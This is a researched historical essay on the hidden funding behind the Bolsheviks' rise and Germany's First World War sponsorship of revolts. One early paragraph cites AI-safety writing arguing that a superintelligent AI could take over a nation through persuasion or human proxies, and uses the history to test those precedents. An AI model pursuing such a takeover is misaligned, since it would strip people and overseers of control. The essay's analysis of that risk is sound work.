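# Hidden funding and foreign sponsorship behind movements said to have risen from almost nothing

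## What would it mean for a movement to start with almost nothing?

The Russian Bolsheviks, Italian Fascists, German Nazis and Chinese Communists all began as very small groups in the early twentieth century and ended up governing large states. The usual explanation is their leaders' gift for persuasion and organisation. Their enemies often claimed instead that a foreign government or a few rich men had secretly paid for their rise. Covert sponsorship here means support that a state or wealthy backer gives a political movement while hiding its role. Some of these claims are supported by good documents, some rest on forgeries, and a fair number fall in between.

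### The four movements

In 1903 a few dozen delegates of the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party, an illegal Marxist party, met in Brussels until the Belgian police made them leave, then continued in London, where they split. Many of the Bolsheviks, the faction that followed Vladimir Lenin, spent the next fourteen years underground, in prison or abroad. On 7 November 1917 the Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government, which had ruled Russia since the Tsar fell earlier that year.

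Benito Mussolini, a socialist newspaper editor until the First World War, founded the Fasci Italiani di Combattimento in Milan on 23 March 1919. By the end of October 1922 his armed followers had marched on Rome and the king had asked him to form a government.

The Nazi Party began as the German Workers' Party, which Anton Drexler and a few associates founded in a Munich hotel on 5 January 1919. A year later it had 55 members. It soon renamed itself the National Socialist German Workers' Party, and its leader, Adolf Hitler, became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

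The Chinese Communist Party held its first congress in July 1921, with thirteen delegates who represented about fifty members. Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China on 1 October 1949.

These are small beginnings, but their exact size is hard to establish because new parties lie about their membership. The German Workers' Party claimed 555 members when it had 55. The Fascists claimed 40,385 at their congress of October 1919 and later cut the figure for that date to about 17,000.

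Writers on artificial intelligence have used these histories as precedents. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) treats Hitler's oratory as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte to argue that an AI could take over a nation through human proxies, and AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* makes a similar argument from small bands of conquistadors. If the political movements owed much of their success to outside money, they are weaker evidence for what persuasion can do alone.

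### Kinds of support, kinds of giver

"Nothing" could mean few members, no money, no weapons or no allies in the police. A movement can have little of one kind of support and plenty of another, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

Cash is the simplest form of support. In-kind support is help other than cash, such as passage across a closed border, rifles, military training, the use of a printing press or a safe place to live. Credit is also support, though it is easy to overlook. A printer who lets a party newspaper's bills run for six months is lending it money, whatever his politics. The loan counts as self-financing if the party eventually pays, but it is a gift if the printer never means to collect. Self-financing is the income a movement raises without an outside patron, which also includes dues, newspaper sales, collections, bequests and, in the Russian case, robbery.

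Official tolerance is a form of in-kind support that should be treated separately because it has no price and does not appear in financial records. For example, a judge may hand down a short sentence for treason, or a police commander may let party men wreck a rival's office. Such favours may be worth more to a movement than any subsidy.

Givers differ too, mostly in what they want. A foreign state usually wants to weaken an enemy or gain an ally. It can pay a great deal, but it can also stop overnight when its policy changes. Business firms often give to protect themselves whichever party wins. They may pay several parties at once, so a company's name on a donor list is poor evidence that its directors wanted that party to win. Wealthy sympathisers are more likely to give from conviction. Members each give little, but they tend to give again the next month, and they also attend meetings.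 Secret givers often use an intermediary, a person or firm that passes the support along and hides where it came from.

### Five tests

Most arguments about secret funding go wrong by answering one question and treating it as the answer to another. A document proves that a payment took place, and a writer concludes that the payment explains the revolution. Five separate questions need answers:

1. How much did the sponsor give? What counts is the amount that reached the movement, which can be far less than the amount a minister approved.
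2. Did it come before or after the movement took off? Early money may have caused the growth. Late money may be a result of it, since donors like to be on good terms with a likely winner. Two of the four movements had a patron on hand at birth: the Thule Society, a Munich club of nationalists and occultists, sponsored the German Workers' Party, and envoys of the Comintern, the body that Moscow set up in 1919 to direct and fund communist parties abroad, pressed the Chinese Communists to hold their first congress.
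3. What was the external share, meaning the part of the movement's income in a given period that came from an outside sponsor?
4. How did the support compare with rival funding, the money and aid available to the movement's opponents at the same time?
5. What was its counterfactual weight? That is, how different would the outcome probably have been without it?

A movement can get most of its money from a foreign sponsor and still have very little compared with its opponents. In an invented example, a small revolutionary party collects 10,000 crowns a year from its members and secretly receives another 90,000 from a foreign ministry. The governing parties, their newspapers and the state's propaganda office spend 12 million crowns a year against it, 120 times its total budget. The foreign subsidy is 90% of the party's income but 0.75% of what its opponents spend.

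This party is both a foreign puppet and a penniless band of believers. It depends on its sponsor, because without the subsidy it would lose nine-tenths of its income and probably its newspaper. But it is also poor, so if it goes on to win, nobody can say it did so by outspending the other side.

Three years later, the party has a mass membership that pays 900,000 crowns a year, and the ministry sends 100,000. The subsidy has risen from 90,000, but the external share has fallen from 90% to 10%. Adding the two years together gives 190,000 out of 1.1 million, or about 17%. All three percentages are correct, and a writer can pick whichever suits their thesis, so an external share is nearly useless without dates.

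This arithmetic doesn't show how much the party's growth depended on the early subsidy. Perhaps the subsidy kept the newspaper alive through a bad year, and the newspaper brought in the members. Or perhaps a lost war would have driven those members to the party whatever it printed. The accounts would look the same in either case. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as what the party bought with the money, what happened when payments stopped for a while, and whether similar parties with similar sponsors had any success. Even then, the answer is a judgement about probabilities, and historians who agree on every payment may disagree about it.

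### What counts as evidence

A ministry's ledger entries are excellent evidence that a government meant to pay a movement, and they usually carry a date. They are weaker evidence of how much money arrived. If the ledger records 120,000 crowns but an intermediary kept 30,000, the movement received only 90,000, and a historian with only the ministry's papers would overstate the subsidy by a third. The same files will probably hold reports from the agents who handled the money, who had every reason to tell their superiors that it was having a great effect.

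Somebody may intercept a letter or a telegram on the way. Such messages are valuable evidence because the people who wrote them did not expect strangers to read them. But conspirators write in code or in the language of trade, and many intermediaries also ran real businesses, so a telegram about a shipment of pencils may refer to a subsidy or to an actual shipment. Whoever publishes the intercepted messages has also chosen which ones to publish.

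The party treasurer's books come closest to showing what the movement could spend. But because he knows the police may raid the office, he enters foreign money as coming from "a friend", leaves it out, or burns the page. When the sponsor's ledger and the recipient's books survive separately and agree, the evidence for a payment is about as strong as it gets in this field.

Memoirs are written later, usually after the writer's interests have changed. A businessman who paid a party may boast of it while the party rules and claim to remember nothing once it has fallen. His enemies have reason to play up the payments, as does a ghostwriter with a book to sell. Taken alone, hostile accusations made at the time are the weakest kind of evidence, because it is easy to call an opponent a paid foreign agent, and in wartime this amounts to a charge of treason. Such an accusation can still be true, and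 it gives historians a lead to check.

The surviving records are a skewed sample. Researchers can read the German Foreign Ministry's files from the First World War largely because Allied armies captured them at the end of the Second World War. Governments that won their wars could keep their files closed for longer. The size of a payment matters too, because a single large payment from a ministry may leave a signed file, while ten thousand collections in beer halls leave only scattered records in local branches, if any. The record therefore probably makes outside money look more important than it was when a sponsor's archive is open, and less important when the archive is closed.

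Hidden funding can leave traces in a movement's spending even when no documents record the source. A party that prints far more newspapers than its sales and dues could cover got the rest of the money from somewhere, perhaps from a patron or from a printer who gave it credit. The absence of documents doesn't prove that conspirators hid the money well, though secrecy tempts people to argue that it does.

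### Old money in today's money

The standard way to convert an old sum in marks or lire into today's money is to multiply it by the rise in consumer prices since then. *Il valore della moneta in Italia dal 1861 al 2025* (2026), from Italy's statistical office, Istat, gives a price index of 2.681 for 1919 and 9,286.869 for 2025, where 1913 is 1. Dividing the 2025 figure by the 1919 figure gives 3,464, so a lira in 1919 bought what 3,464 lire would buy in 2025. That is 1.79 euros at the fixed rate of 1,936.27 lire to the euro. Istat began compiling its index officially only in 1928 and reconstructed the earlier years, including those of Mussolini's rise, from other series.

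The Bundesbank's *Kaufkraftäquivalente historischer Beträge in deutschen Währungen* gives the value of a mark in 2025 euros. The table below sets those figures beside values for the lira, calculated by Istat's method, and the average dollar rates for each year from Marcuse's *Historical Dollar-to-Marks Currency Conversion Page* (2005). The German currency in the last row is the Reichsmark, which replaced the mark in 1924.

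| Year | One mark, in 2025 euros | Marks to the dollar | One lira, in 2025 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 6.6 | 4.23 | 4.80 |
| 1917 | 2.9 | 5.77 | 2.53 |
| 1919 | 1.4 | 32.85 | 1.79 |
| 1921 | 0.5 | 83.02 | 1.15 |
| 1922 | no figure | 430.48 | 1.16 |
| 1932 | 5.5 | 4.21 | 1.27 |

It is therefore impossible to tell what "a million marks" was worth without knowing the year. The exchange rate also matters for foreign sponsors. The mark fell faster against the dollar than against German goods, so a donor with foreign currency could buy more in Germany as the mark collapsed. By these figures, a dollar changed into marks bought about 28 euros' worth of goods in Germany in 1914 and about 46 euros' worth in 1919.

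All these numbers are rough. The Bundesbank's *Purchasing power comparisons of historical amounts of money* warns that conversions are least informative for exceptional years, naming the First World War and its aftermath, the hyperinflation and the Great Depression. The Nazi Party started and grew in those years. The Bundesbank gives no figure for 1922 or 1923, because an annual average means little when prices rise that fast, though the Swedish Economy Museum's *Historical Currency Converter* suggests a billion marks of 1923 as an example to try. Even in a calm year, the result depends heavily on the choice of goods. A mark of 1882 was worth 28 euros of 2024 by the price of potatoes, but 3 euros by the price of wheat flour.

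Consumer prices may not be the right measure. Marcuse converts a German salary of 6,000 marks in 1938 into 2017 dollars and gets $33,700 by adjusting for prices, but $537,000 by taking the same share of national output. Williamson and Cain, in *Defining Measures of Worth*, find a similar spread for an American accountant's pay in 1931, from $40,000 to more than $668,000 in 2021 dollars. The estimates differ so much because economies have grown much faster than prices. Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, use a price index for what a sum could buy, wages or output per head for the standing an income gave its owner, and the share of national output for economic power.

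A political subsidy mostly buys people's time and printed paper, so wages are probably a better guide to its value than grocery prices, and share of national output is better still for comparing a sponsor's money with a government's. The Bundesbank advises comparing an old sum with the wages, prices and national product of its own day. There is even more reason to do this for Russia and China, because the rouble was losing value quickly in 1917 and China had no single national currency in the 1920s. In the invented country, if a party organiser earns 2,000 crowns a year, the ministry's 90,000 crowns will employ 45 of them for a year.

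## How did the Bolsheviks pay their way before 1917?

Between the split of 1903 and the revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks lived mostly on money they raised, borrowed, inherited or stole inside Russia. It came in large, irregular sums, so they could be nearly bankrupt one year and have more banknotes than they could safely spend the next.

Nobody has yet drawn up full accounts of the Bolsheviks' finances before 1917. In *On the Task of Creating a Financial History of the CPSU*, Belykh (2019) lists the main sources as dues, gifts from sympathetic merchants and intellectuals, and robbery. He complains that Soviet historians wrote almost nothing about their own party's money, although they professed to believe that material causes drive history. John Biggart, a British historian, has done much of the archival work since. In *The Case of the Debt to Anna Ivanovna Umnova*, Biggart (2023) explains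 that subscriptions became unreliable after the failed revolution of 1905 and the repression that followed, so the faction relied on large sums from a few people.

### Rich friends and foreign comrades

The novelist Maxim Gorky was the leading fundraiser. *The Other Bolsheviks* (Williams, 1986) quotes his recollection that hundreds of thousands of roubles passed through his hands for the Social Democrats between 1901 and 1917. Tens of thousands were his own, and the rest came from the rich. That total covers the whole party, including the Mensheviks, the faction that opposed Lenin.

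Gorky also described how Leonid Krasin, an engineer who ran much of the Bolsheviks' underground work, raised money from the textile magnate Savva Morozov. Morozov put his personal income at about 60,000 roubles a year and offered 20,000. Krasin said that 24,000 would be better, got it, and asked for five months' money in advance. The story comes from a friend's memoir, so the figures may be approximate. Morozov died in 1905, so the arrangement cannot have lasted long.

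Help from abroad was smaller and came with conditions. Joseph Fels, an American soap manufacturer, lent the money that kept the party's 1907 London congress going. A year later the International Socialist Bureau in Brussels was still pressing Lenin to repay it, and he was also behind with the party's annual dues of 900 francs. Williams reports that the German Social Democrats, then an opposition party, promised 25,000 marks for the Russian parliamentary elections of 1912, but only if the Russian factions reunited, which they did not.

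### The Tiflis robbery

Robberies, known as "expropriations", brought in far more. In December 1905 Bolsheviks took more than 200,000 roubles from a bank near Tiflis, now Tbilisi, and spent the money on weapons. Latvian Social Democrats took 170,743 roubles from a Helsinki bank for the Bolsheviks in February 1906, and a raid in Kutais the next month yielded 15,000, which the robbers sent to St Petersburg in wine bottles. A mail train robbery near Ufa brought in another 250,000, though the party's central committee and regional branches shared that money. The Socialist Revolutionaries, a rival party with its base among the peasants, took even more, nearly a million roubles, from a single Moscow bank in March 1906.

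Party congresses in 1906 and 1907 condemned expropriations, and the 1907 congress also ordered the fighting squads to disband. The Bolshevik Centre, the faction's secret leadership, continued the robberies anyway. On 26 June 1907, a few weeks after the second congress's vote, two carriages crossed Erevan Square in Tiflis with an escort of seven Cossacks. The first carried two bank officials and a shipment of cash, and the second carried three army officers. Men in the street and on the rooftops threw eight bombs, by Williams's count, and the robbers drove off with the first carriage. Their leader, Semen Ter-Petrosyan, known as Kamo, was on the square disguised as a police officer. He left for Finland a few days later with the money hidden in women's clothing.

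The number of dead is uncertain. Georgia About's *About History* (2012) gives about forty, while Milton, in *When Stalin Robbed A Bank*, counts six civilians.

The safest estimate of the haul is about 250,000 roubles. Popular accounts give either 341,000 or 241,000. The higher figure is close to the first news cables. On 28 June the Gisborne Times, in *Russian Bomb Outrage* (1907), reported a loss of £34,000, and a New York Times headline gave $170,000. Both come to more than 320,000 roubles at the exchange rates of the day. But the State Bank did not know how much it had lost, and historians who have used party and police papers give lower figures. Williams gives 260,000, and Biggart (2019), in *The Shmit Bequest*, gives about 250,000 for what the Bolsheviks received in all. The popular figure of 241,000 is close to these, though it differs from 341,000 by a single digit and could be a copying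 slip.

Much of the money was in 500-rouble notes, and the authorities had the serial numbers. The Bolsheviks forged new numbers and planned to change the notes at banks across Europe in January 1908. But one of their helpers was Yakov Zhitomirsky, a medical student whom the Okhrana, the Tsar's secret police, had been paying 250 marks a month since 1902. Bank clerks in Munich, Berlin, Zurich and Paris had the list of numbers, and police arrested Bolsheviks in several cities, four of them in Geneva. The police caught Maxim Litvinov, who had organised the exchange, with notes on him but soon let him go. Kamo was already in a Berlin jail, where he pretended to be mad.

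Krasin cashed some notes after the arrests. The Okhrana first believed he had changed 200,000 roubles' worth, but the true amount was nearer 40,000, or about 16% of the haul. The faction could also spend the smaller notes, so the total was higher by an unknown amount. Writers who treat the robbery as a quarter of a million roubles for the revolution greatly overstate how much the faction spent.

### The Shmit inheritance

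Nikolai Shmit owned a furniture factory in Moscow and, through his mother's family, shares in one of the Morozov textile firms. He helped arm the Moscow rising of December 1905, during which the factory burned down. He died in a prison hospital in February 1907, aged 23. He left no written will, but had told his elder sister Ekaterina that he wanted the Bolsheviks to have money.

Under Russian law everything went to their brother Alexei, who was 17. That summer Lenin and several colleagues met the boy and his lawyers at a house in Finland and asked him to give up his claim so that the estate would pass to his two sisters. Viktor Taratuta, the Bolsheviks' negotiator, added that they would "remove" anyone who held up the money. Alexei gave up his claim and later received 17,000 roubles. The report of the threat comes from a lawyer who acted for the Bolsheviks, so it is hard to dismiss as an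 enemy's invention.

Ekaterina was tougher. In Nice that autumn Taratuta demanded a promissory note for two million roubles and, according to her and her husband, the lawyer Nikolai Andrikanis, threatened to have Andrikanis killed. She insisted on arbitration. A panel of mostly Socialist Revolutionaries met in Paris in December 1907 and again the following summer, by which time the Morozov firm had valued Nikolai's holding at 257,967 roubles. Each sister's half was worth 128,983 roubles, and the claim to two million was dropped.

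Ekaterina paid the Bolsheviks 85,000 roubles and wrote off 25,000 in old loans to them and Gorky. Williams writes that only 43,983 roubles of her half of the inheritance reached the Bolsheviks, but Biggart shows that this sum went to tax, Alexei, legal costs and the factory's workers.

The younger sister, Elizaveta, was willing to hand over her share but first needed a husband who was not wanted by the Russian police, which ruled out her lover, Taratuta. Krasin wrote to Gorky that it would be a crime to lose the money for want of a bridegroom, and the party found one in Alexander Ignatiev, a general's son who had smuggled weapons for the Bolsheviks. The two married at the Russian embassy church in Paris in October 1908. Elizaveta collected her inheritance, gave it to the faction and went back to Taratuta.

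Lenin's receipt for Elizaveta Shmit's money survives. Stalin Digital Archive's *Acknowledgment of Receipt of the Shmit Legacy* dates it to 13 November 1909 and gives the sum as 275,984 francs, or about 104,000 roubles. This is very close to Biggart's total of 103,500 roubles for Elizaveta. But six Bolshevik leaders had already signed for 124,915 francs from her in February. Together, the two receipts would come to about 151,000 roubles, more than her half of the estate. The later receipt may include the earlier payment, or some of the money may have been her sister Ekaterina's, since Ekaterina passed part of her own share through Elizaveta.

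Biggart concludes that the Bolsheviks obtained about 83% of what Nikolai left in the Morozov firm, counting the cancelled loans. In cash they got about 188,500 roubles, or 73%.

Yuli Martov, the Menshevik leader, attacked these dealings in a 1911 pamphlet. Biggart argues that most later accounts shared his hostility and likened Bolshevik methods to those of the Camorra, the Neapolitan crime syndicate. They usually portray the sisters as naive accomplices who let Lenin's faction take a legacy meant for the whole party. Biggart finds instead that both women tried conscientiously to carry out their brother's wishes, even when the Bolsheviks objected, and that an unwritten will would have caused a dispute whoever the parties were. The Mensheviks wanted the money too. Ekaterina recalled that two of them, one a founder of the movement, asked her for a two-million-rouble note of their own.

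Biggart makes the stronger case about who was entitled to the money, but Martov was not far wrong about the methods used to get it. Biggart's own article documents threats against a teenager's representatives and against a man who stood in the way of the faction getting a fortune, and a legal right to the money would not excuse those threats.

### A debt of 4,600 roubles

In December 1907 Krasin borrowed 4,600 roubles for the Bolshevik Centre from Anna Umnova, who probably taught on the higher courses for women in St Petersburg. She had raised the money by borrowing from a bank against securities, at 6.5% to 8.5% interest, and Krasin promised to repay her within two months. She got 600 roubles back in March 1908 and another 500 later that year. By the spring of 1909 she was paying the bank's interest herself.

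In June 1909 Taratuta, the Bolsheviks' former cashier, expected another 125,000 roubles from the inheritance. He set aside 25,000 for a congress and spread the rest over three years, which allowed the faction at most 3,000 roubles a month. The 3,500 still owed to Umnova was more than a month's budget. Morozov alone had once promised two-thirds of the monthly budget, and the Tiflis haul would have covered nearly seven years if the Bolsheviks could have spent it all.

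But Biggart doubts that lack of cash explains the delay. Ekaterina had handed over 45,000 roubles by September 1908, more than enough to repay Umnova. By then the Bolsheviks were splitting into two camps, one around Lenin and the other around Krasin and the philosopher Alexander Bogdanov, and neither wanted to pay. The Bolshevik Centre voted in January 1909 to repay the debt, with only Lenin against, and he voted against it again in June. Umnova got her 3,500 roubles in March 1910, without the outstanding interest, from the treasury of the briefly reunited party.

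### How the money divided them

Lenin and Bogdanov quarrelled publicly about philosophy and about whether to keep deputies in the Duma, the Russian parliament. Williams argues that many of these quarrels were also about money, and the timing supports him. In August 1908 the faction set up a finance commission that included Lenin's wife Nadezhda Krupskaya, Taratuta and the police agent Zhitomirsky, but nobody from Bogdanov's circle. In February 1909 Krasin, who distrusted Zhitomirsky, took from him 48 of the remaining Tiflis notes, with a face value of 24,000 roubles. The Bolshevik Centre accused Krasin and Bogdanov of seizing its property. Stalin, then an organiser in Baku, also thought the quarrel had probably begun over money.

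The Bolsheviks then had to defend the funds against the Mensheviks. Under a peace agreement of January 1910, Lenin promised to place much of the Shmit money with three German Social Democrats, Karl Kautsky, Franz Mehring and Clara Zetkin, but he kept control of about half. All three trustees resigned in the autumn of 1911, worn out by Russian claimants. Lenin hired lawyers to get the money back from Zetkin but never succeeded.

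The money Lenin had kept, together with a first payment from the trustees, was enough for a political break. In January 1912 he gathered twelve supporters and two Mensheviks in Prague, and they elected a central committee for the whole party. Biggart thinks the inheritance made this possible. The timing seems to support him, but Lenin had been trying to get rid of his rivals for years, and a meeting of fourteen people did not need a large sum. The money probably mattered more because it had kept his newspaper and staff going until then.

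### When were the Bolsheviks poor?

| Years | Known money, in roubles | Does "minimal resources" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1903–04 | Gifts, Morozov's among them | Yes |
| 1905–07 | Nearly 900,000 from five robberies, some of it shared or unusable | No |
| 1908–11 | About 188,500 in cash from the Shmit estate and 40,000 from Tiflis notes | No, by the standards of exiles |
| 1912–13 | What Lenin had kept of the Shmit money | Increasingly |
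| 1914–16 | No large sum known | Yes |

Williams writes that the Bolsheviks nearly collapsed in 1904 for lack of money. By January 1909, a delegate of the Bund, the Jewish workers' party, thought them strong compared with the Mensheviks because they had money and at least some people. Their budget of 3,000 roubles a month was still small for a group that hoped to overthrow the Russian Empire.

In March 1912 Lenin was still telling Gorky that the party had a healthy treasury. Its finances then worsened, and Biggart describes 1912 to 1916 as a time of financial hardship and political impotence for Lenin's group.

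An Okhrana police report, published in Senn's *Russian Emigre Funds in Switzerland, 1916*, gives some idea of how the exiles lived at the end of that period. It describes a meeting in Geneva in October 1916, where socialist exiles compared the mutual-aid funds they ran for members in need. The Zurich fund, the largest, had about 160 paying members and a turnover of 5,000 francs a year. At pre-war exchange rates, that was less than the monthly sum Morozov had promised. The Bern fund had taken in 250 francs in half a year, and seven Bolsheviks in Lausanne had collected about 200 in three months. Krupskaya, secretary of the funds' joint office, reported on its work, and the delegates discussed how to pay for a tuberculosis sanatorium.

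These were welfare funds, so a secret party treasury would not have appeared in their books. The German government was already paying Alexander Helphand, a socialist known as Parvus, to stir up revolution in Russia. The report cannot rule out that some of his money had reached Lenin, but it does show that many of the people around Lenin were poor four months before the Tsar fell.

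## What did Germany get for its money when it tried to start revolts in enemy empires?

Helphand was one of many recipients. From August 1914 the German government paid exiles, gun-runners, tribal chiefs and propagandists to stir up revolt in the British, French and Russian empires. It hoped that its enemies would have to send troops away from the European fronts, and that one of them might drop out of the war. Bismarck had already used this method in 1866, when he raised a legion of Hungarian exiles against Austria.

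Germany paid other people to rebel largely because it was weak outside Europe. Orient XXI's *German Asymmetric Warfare in World War I* stresses that Germany could spare no troops for the Middle East, and that the land route to Istanbul stayed closed until Serbia's defeat at the end of 1915.

### Oppenheim's plan

Max von Oppenheim, an amateur Orientalist who had lived in Egypt from 1896 to 1910, set out the Islamic part of the programme in a memorandum of October 1914. A modern edition is titled *Geld darf keine Rolle spielen*, or "money must be no object". He wanted revolts in French North Africa, Russian Central Asia and above all British India, with its 80 million Muslims. He told the chancellor that the mere threat of a rising in India would make Britain accept peace on German terms.

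Oppenheim ran a new propaganda bureau in Berlin, the Intelligence Office for the East. The Foreign Office and a political section of the General Staff shared control of operations, and the General Staff's section also dealt with Ireland, Russia and the United States. The embassy and the military mission in Istanbul had their own views, so decisions were slow. Agents further east mostly decided for themselves, since a telegram to Tehran could take five days and none could reach Afghanistan.

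In *Germany and Jihad*, Krug finds that the propaganda effort had financial problems despite its state funding, and that many emissaries knew little about local customs and gave themselves away.

### The call to jihad

The Ottoman government wanted gold before it would fight, and Germany delivered two million Turkish pounds in October 1914, worth about 37 million marks at pre-war rates. Ottoman warships attacked Russian ports at the end of the month. On 14 November an official in Istanbul read out five fatwas, or legal opinions, which made it a duty for Muslims everywhere to fight Britain, France and Russia. They threatened divine punishment for any Muslim who fought the Ottomans, Germany or Austria. In *Rival jihads*, Rogan (2016) puts the number of Muslims worldwide at about 270 million, of whom 140 million lived under the three enemy empires.

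Hardly any Muslims in the enemy empires rebelled. *Jihad, Holy War (Ottoman Empire)* (Lüdke, 2018) argues that the Germans badly overrated the sultan's authority. He was the Sunni caliph, so he could not bind Shia Muslims, and the Young Turk reformers had recently reduced him to a constitutional monarch. In the first winter of the war, the Ottoman army lost most of a force of over 100,000 men in the Caucasus, which gave others little reason to join its side.

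Britain and France also competed for Muslim loyalty. Britain promised to keep its war out of the province containing Mecca and Medina, and the Aga Khan and the All-India Muslim League declared their support for the British king. Rogan suspects that colonial officials helped to write some of these declarations. But colonial subjects could have their own reasons to stay loyal. *Small Nations and Colonial Peripheries in World War I* (Barry, Dal Lago and Healy, 2016) reports that the elite in Senegal took pride in helping France and expected a reward, though most other Senegalese did not share their enthusiasm.

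The most serious mutiny came in Singapore in February 1915, when about 500 Indian Muslim soldiers rose against their officers. The British needed French, Russian and Japanese marines to help put it down. The mutiny killed 47 soldiers and civilians, and firing squads later shot 47 mutineers. The fatwas had influenced the leaders, but so had Ghadar, an Indian revolutionary movement that emigrants had founded in the United States. The mutineers opened a camp that held German sailors but failed to persuade them to join.

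The Tsar's order to draft local men for war labour set off a far larger Muslim revolt in Russian Central Asia in the summer of 1916. The order did more to raise Muslims against an enemy of Germany than Oppenheim's bureau did.

The Senussi, a religious order in eastern Libya, had the main success in North Africa. The order, whose leaders included Ottoman officers, invaded Egypt in late 1915 and drove British forces back along the coast. The British feared that Egyptians would rise in sympathy, but no uprising came, and British troops had regained the initiative by March 1916.

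Germany also looked for recruits among its prisoners. It put captured Muslim soldiers in a special camp near Berlin with suitable food and a mosque that the Kaiser had paid for. Ahmed bin Hussein, a Moroccan farmer, recalled that when a German soldier and an Ottoman officer asked who wanted to go to Istanbul, twelve men volunteered and the others were afraid. American consuls reported that as many as 3,000 North African former prisoners had gone to Baghdad with Ottoman forces. That was a fair number of soldiers, but it did not amount to an uprising in French Africa.

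### Did the threat tie down British troops?

Rogan accepts that the call to jihad did not start a mass revolt, but argues that it influenced the British, diverting by his estimate over one and a half million soldiers from the Western Front to the Middle East. Lüdke calls Germany's attempt to start revolts in the colonies a miserable failure. He gives the Ottomans more credit for using jihad for a more modest purpose, keeping Muslims inside their own empire loyal.

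Rogan's total overstates what the jihad achieved. He counts 500,000 men at Gallipoli, nearly 800,000 Indian soldiers across the Middle East, and thousands more in Palestine and Syria. The two large figures add up to nearly 1.3 million, but they overlap because some Indian soldiers served at Gallipoli. More importantly, most of these men would have had to fight the Ottoman army even if the sultan had not called for jihad. Indian troops landed at the head of the Persian Gulf on 6 November 1914, eight days before the fatwas, and Britain had to defend the Suez Canal in any case.

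Rogan is more convincing about particular decisions. As the Gallipoli campaign failed, British ministers feared that the defeat would revive the jihad and pressed for an advance on Baghdad to restore British prestige. The advance ended with the surrender of over 13,000 men at Kut in April 1916. During the siege, the Ottomans printed leaflets in Indian languages urging soldiers to kill their officers and change sides. Yet there was much less disloyalty than the British had feared. The official history lists no more than 72 Indian soldiers as missing by the end, less than 1% of the Indians who surrendered.

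Germany's money probably diverted some British troops, though nobody can say how many. Oppenheim had promised that Britain would make peace, but it sent more troops, sponsored its own Arab revolt against the Ottomans, and took Baghdad and Jerusalem in 1917.

### Persia and Afghanistan

Germany came closer to success in Persia, a neutral country that Britain and Russia had divided into zones of influence. From early 1915 its agents won over many tribal chiefs with bribes and promises of independence. When pan-Islamic propaganda failed to attract influential politicians, the agents switched to Persian nationalism and made a pact with the Democratic Party. Most of the gendarmerie, a force under Swedish officers, sided with the Germans.

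The Germans' attempted coup in Persia in November 1915 failed. Orient XXI blames the Germans there, among them the military attaché, Count Kanitz, who had secretly promised the British envoy's wife that he would warn her of any attack. But more discreet agents would still have faced the Russian troops marching on Tehran, and the Shah decided at the last moment to stay in his capital rather than leave with Germany's supporters.

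Germany's Afghan venture depended on persuading the emir, Habibullah, to invade British India. Oskar von Niedermayer, an army officer, and Werner Otto von Hentig, a diplomat, crossed the Persian desert and reached Kabul in the autumn of 1915 with two Indian nationalists. Habibullah kept them waiting, then in January 1916 signed a draft treaty that required Germany to supply 100,000 rifles, 300 guns and £10 million. Germany had no way to deliver them. Britain was already paying Habibullah a subsidy, and he stayed neutral.

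### Rifles for India and Ireland

Ghadar planned a rising in the Indian army for February 1915, but the police had an informer inside the plot and broke it up. German agents in the United States bought several thousand rifles for India and loaded them onto a schooner, the *Annie Larsen*. The schooner was supposed to meet a tanker off Mexico, but the two ships missed each other, and American officials seized the rifles that summer.

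In Ireland, Germany worked with Sir Roger Casement, a retired British consul who had become an Irish nationalist. He came to Berlin in 1914 to ask for arms and recruit a brigade from captured Irish soldiers. Fewer than 60 prisoners joined. In April 1916 Germany sent 20,000 captured Russian rifles in a ship disguised as a Norwegian freighter. The Royal Navy caught the ship, and its captain sank it with its cargo. Casement thought the German help was far too small, so he landed from a submarine hoping to get the planned rising postponed, but the police arrested him within hours.

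The rebels rose in Dublin on 24 April without the rifles and surrendered five days later. Britain executed their leaders and then hanged Casement, which turned Irish opinion sharply against British rule. Republicans won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats in the election of December 1918, a month after Germany had lost the war. The rising did Britain great harm in the long run, but most of the harm came too late to help Germany, and the British executions contributed more to it than German weapons did.

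### Finland and the Tsar's other subjects

Germany also secretly backed non-Russian exiles from the Tsar's empire, including Ukrainians, Georgians, Lithuanians and Finns. In 1916 some of them formed the League of Russia's Foreign Peoples with German help and appealed to President Woodrow Wilson. They got publicity but started no revolts.

The Finns did better. From 1915 about 1,900 young men slipped out of Finland, many of them through neutral Sweden, and trained in northern Germany. They formed a Prussian light infantry battalion and fought the Russians near Riga. Most of them went home in February 1918, a few weeks into a civil war between Finnish conservatives, known as the Whites, and socialist Reds. The Whites had few trained officers, so the volunteers filled that role. Germany then landed about 10,000 soldiers, who took Helsinki in April. The Finnish parliament elected a German prince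 as king that October, but he gave up the throne after Germany's defeat without ever reaching the country.

Training Finnish volunteers was probably the best value in the whole programme. Germany trained them for three years, and they were harder to intercept on the way home than a cargo of rifles. But they could do little in Finland until the Russian state had collapsed, and German troops completed their victory.

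### What did it cost?

Historians often cite a Foreign Office account from the end of January 1918, which put special wartime spending at about 382 million marks, including about 40 million (a little over 10%) for Russia. Converted from 1917 prices, those sums are very roughly 1.1 billion and 116 million of today's euros. Germany spent well over 100 billion marks on the war, so the 382 million was less than 0.4% of the total.

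Only part of the 382 million marks went to revolutionaries, because the sum also covered propaganda and other special purposes around the world, including efforts to influence opinion in neutral countries. The figures also include money that officials had approved but not yet spent, which seems to have been about a third of the Russian allocation. The Russian total does not show how much the Bolsheviks received, because Germany also paid other socialists, newspapers and national movements.

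The Foreign Office total also leaves out what the army spent on training the Finns and the value of the rifles that sank off Ireland, so it should not be read as the cost of the whole programme. It still gives a sense of how large the £10 million in Habibullah's draft treaty was. That sum came to about 200 million marks at pre-war rates, more than half of what the Foreign Office had set aside for the entire world.

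### Who was using whom?

*Transnationalism and insurrection* (Jenkins, Liebau and Schmid, 2020) argues that the Indian, Persian and Algerian–Tunisian committees in Berlin were central actors, and that the activists' pre-war networks shaped Germany's programme. This challenges the usual picture of exiles as hired hands, which fits Dutch and British critics' description of the jihad as "made in Germany".

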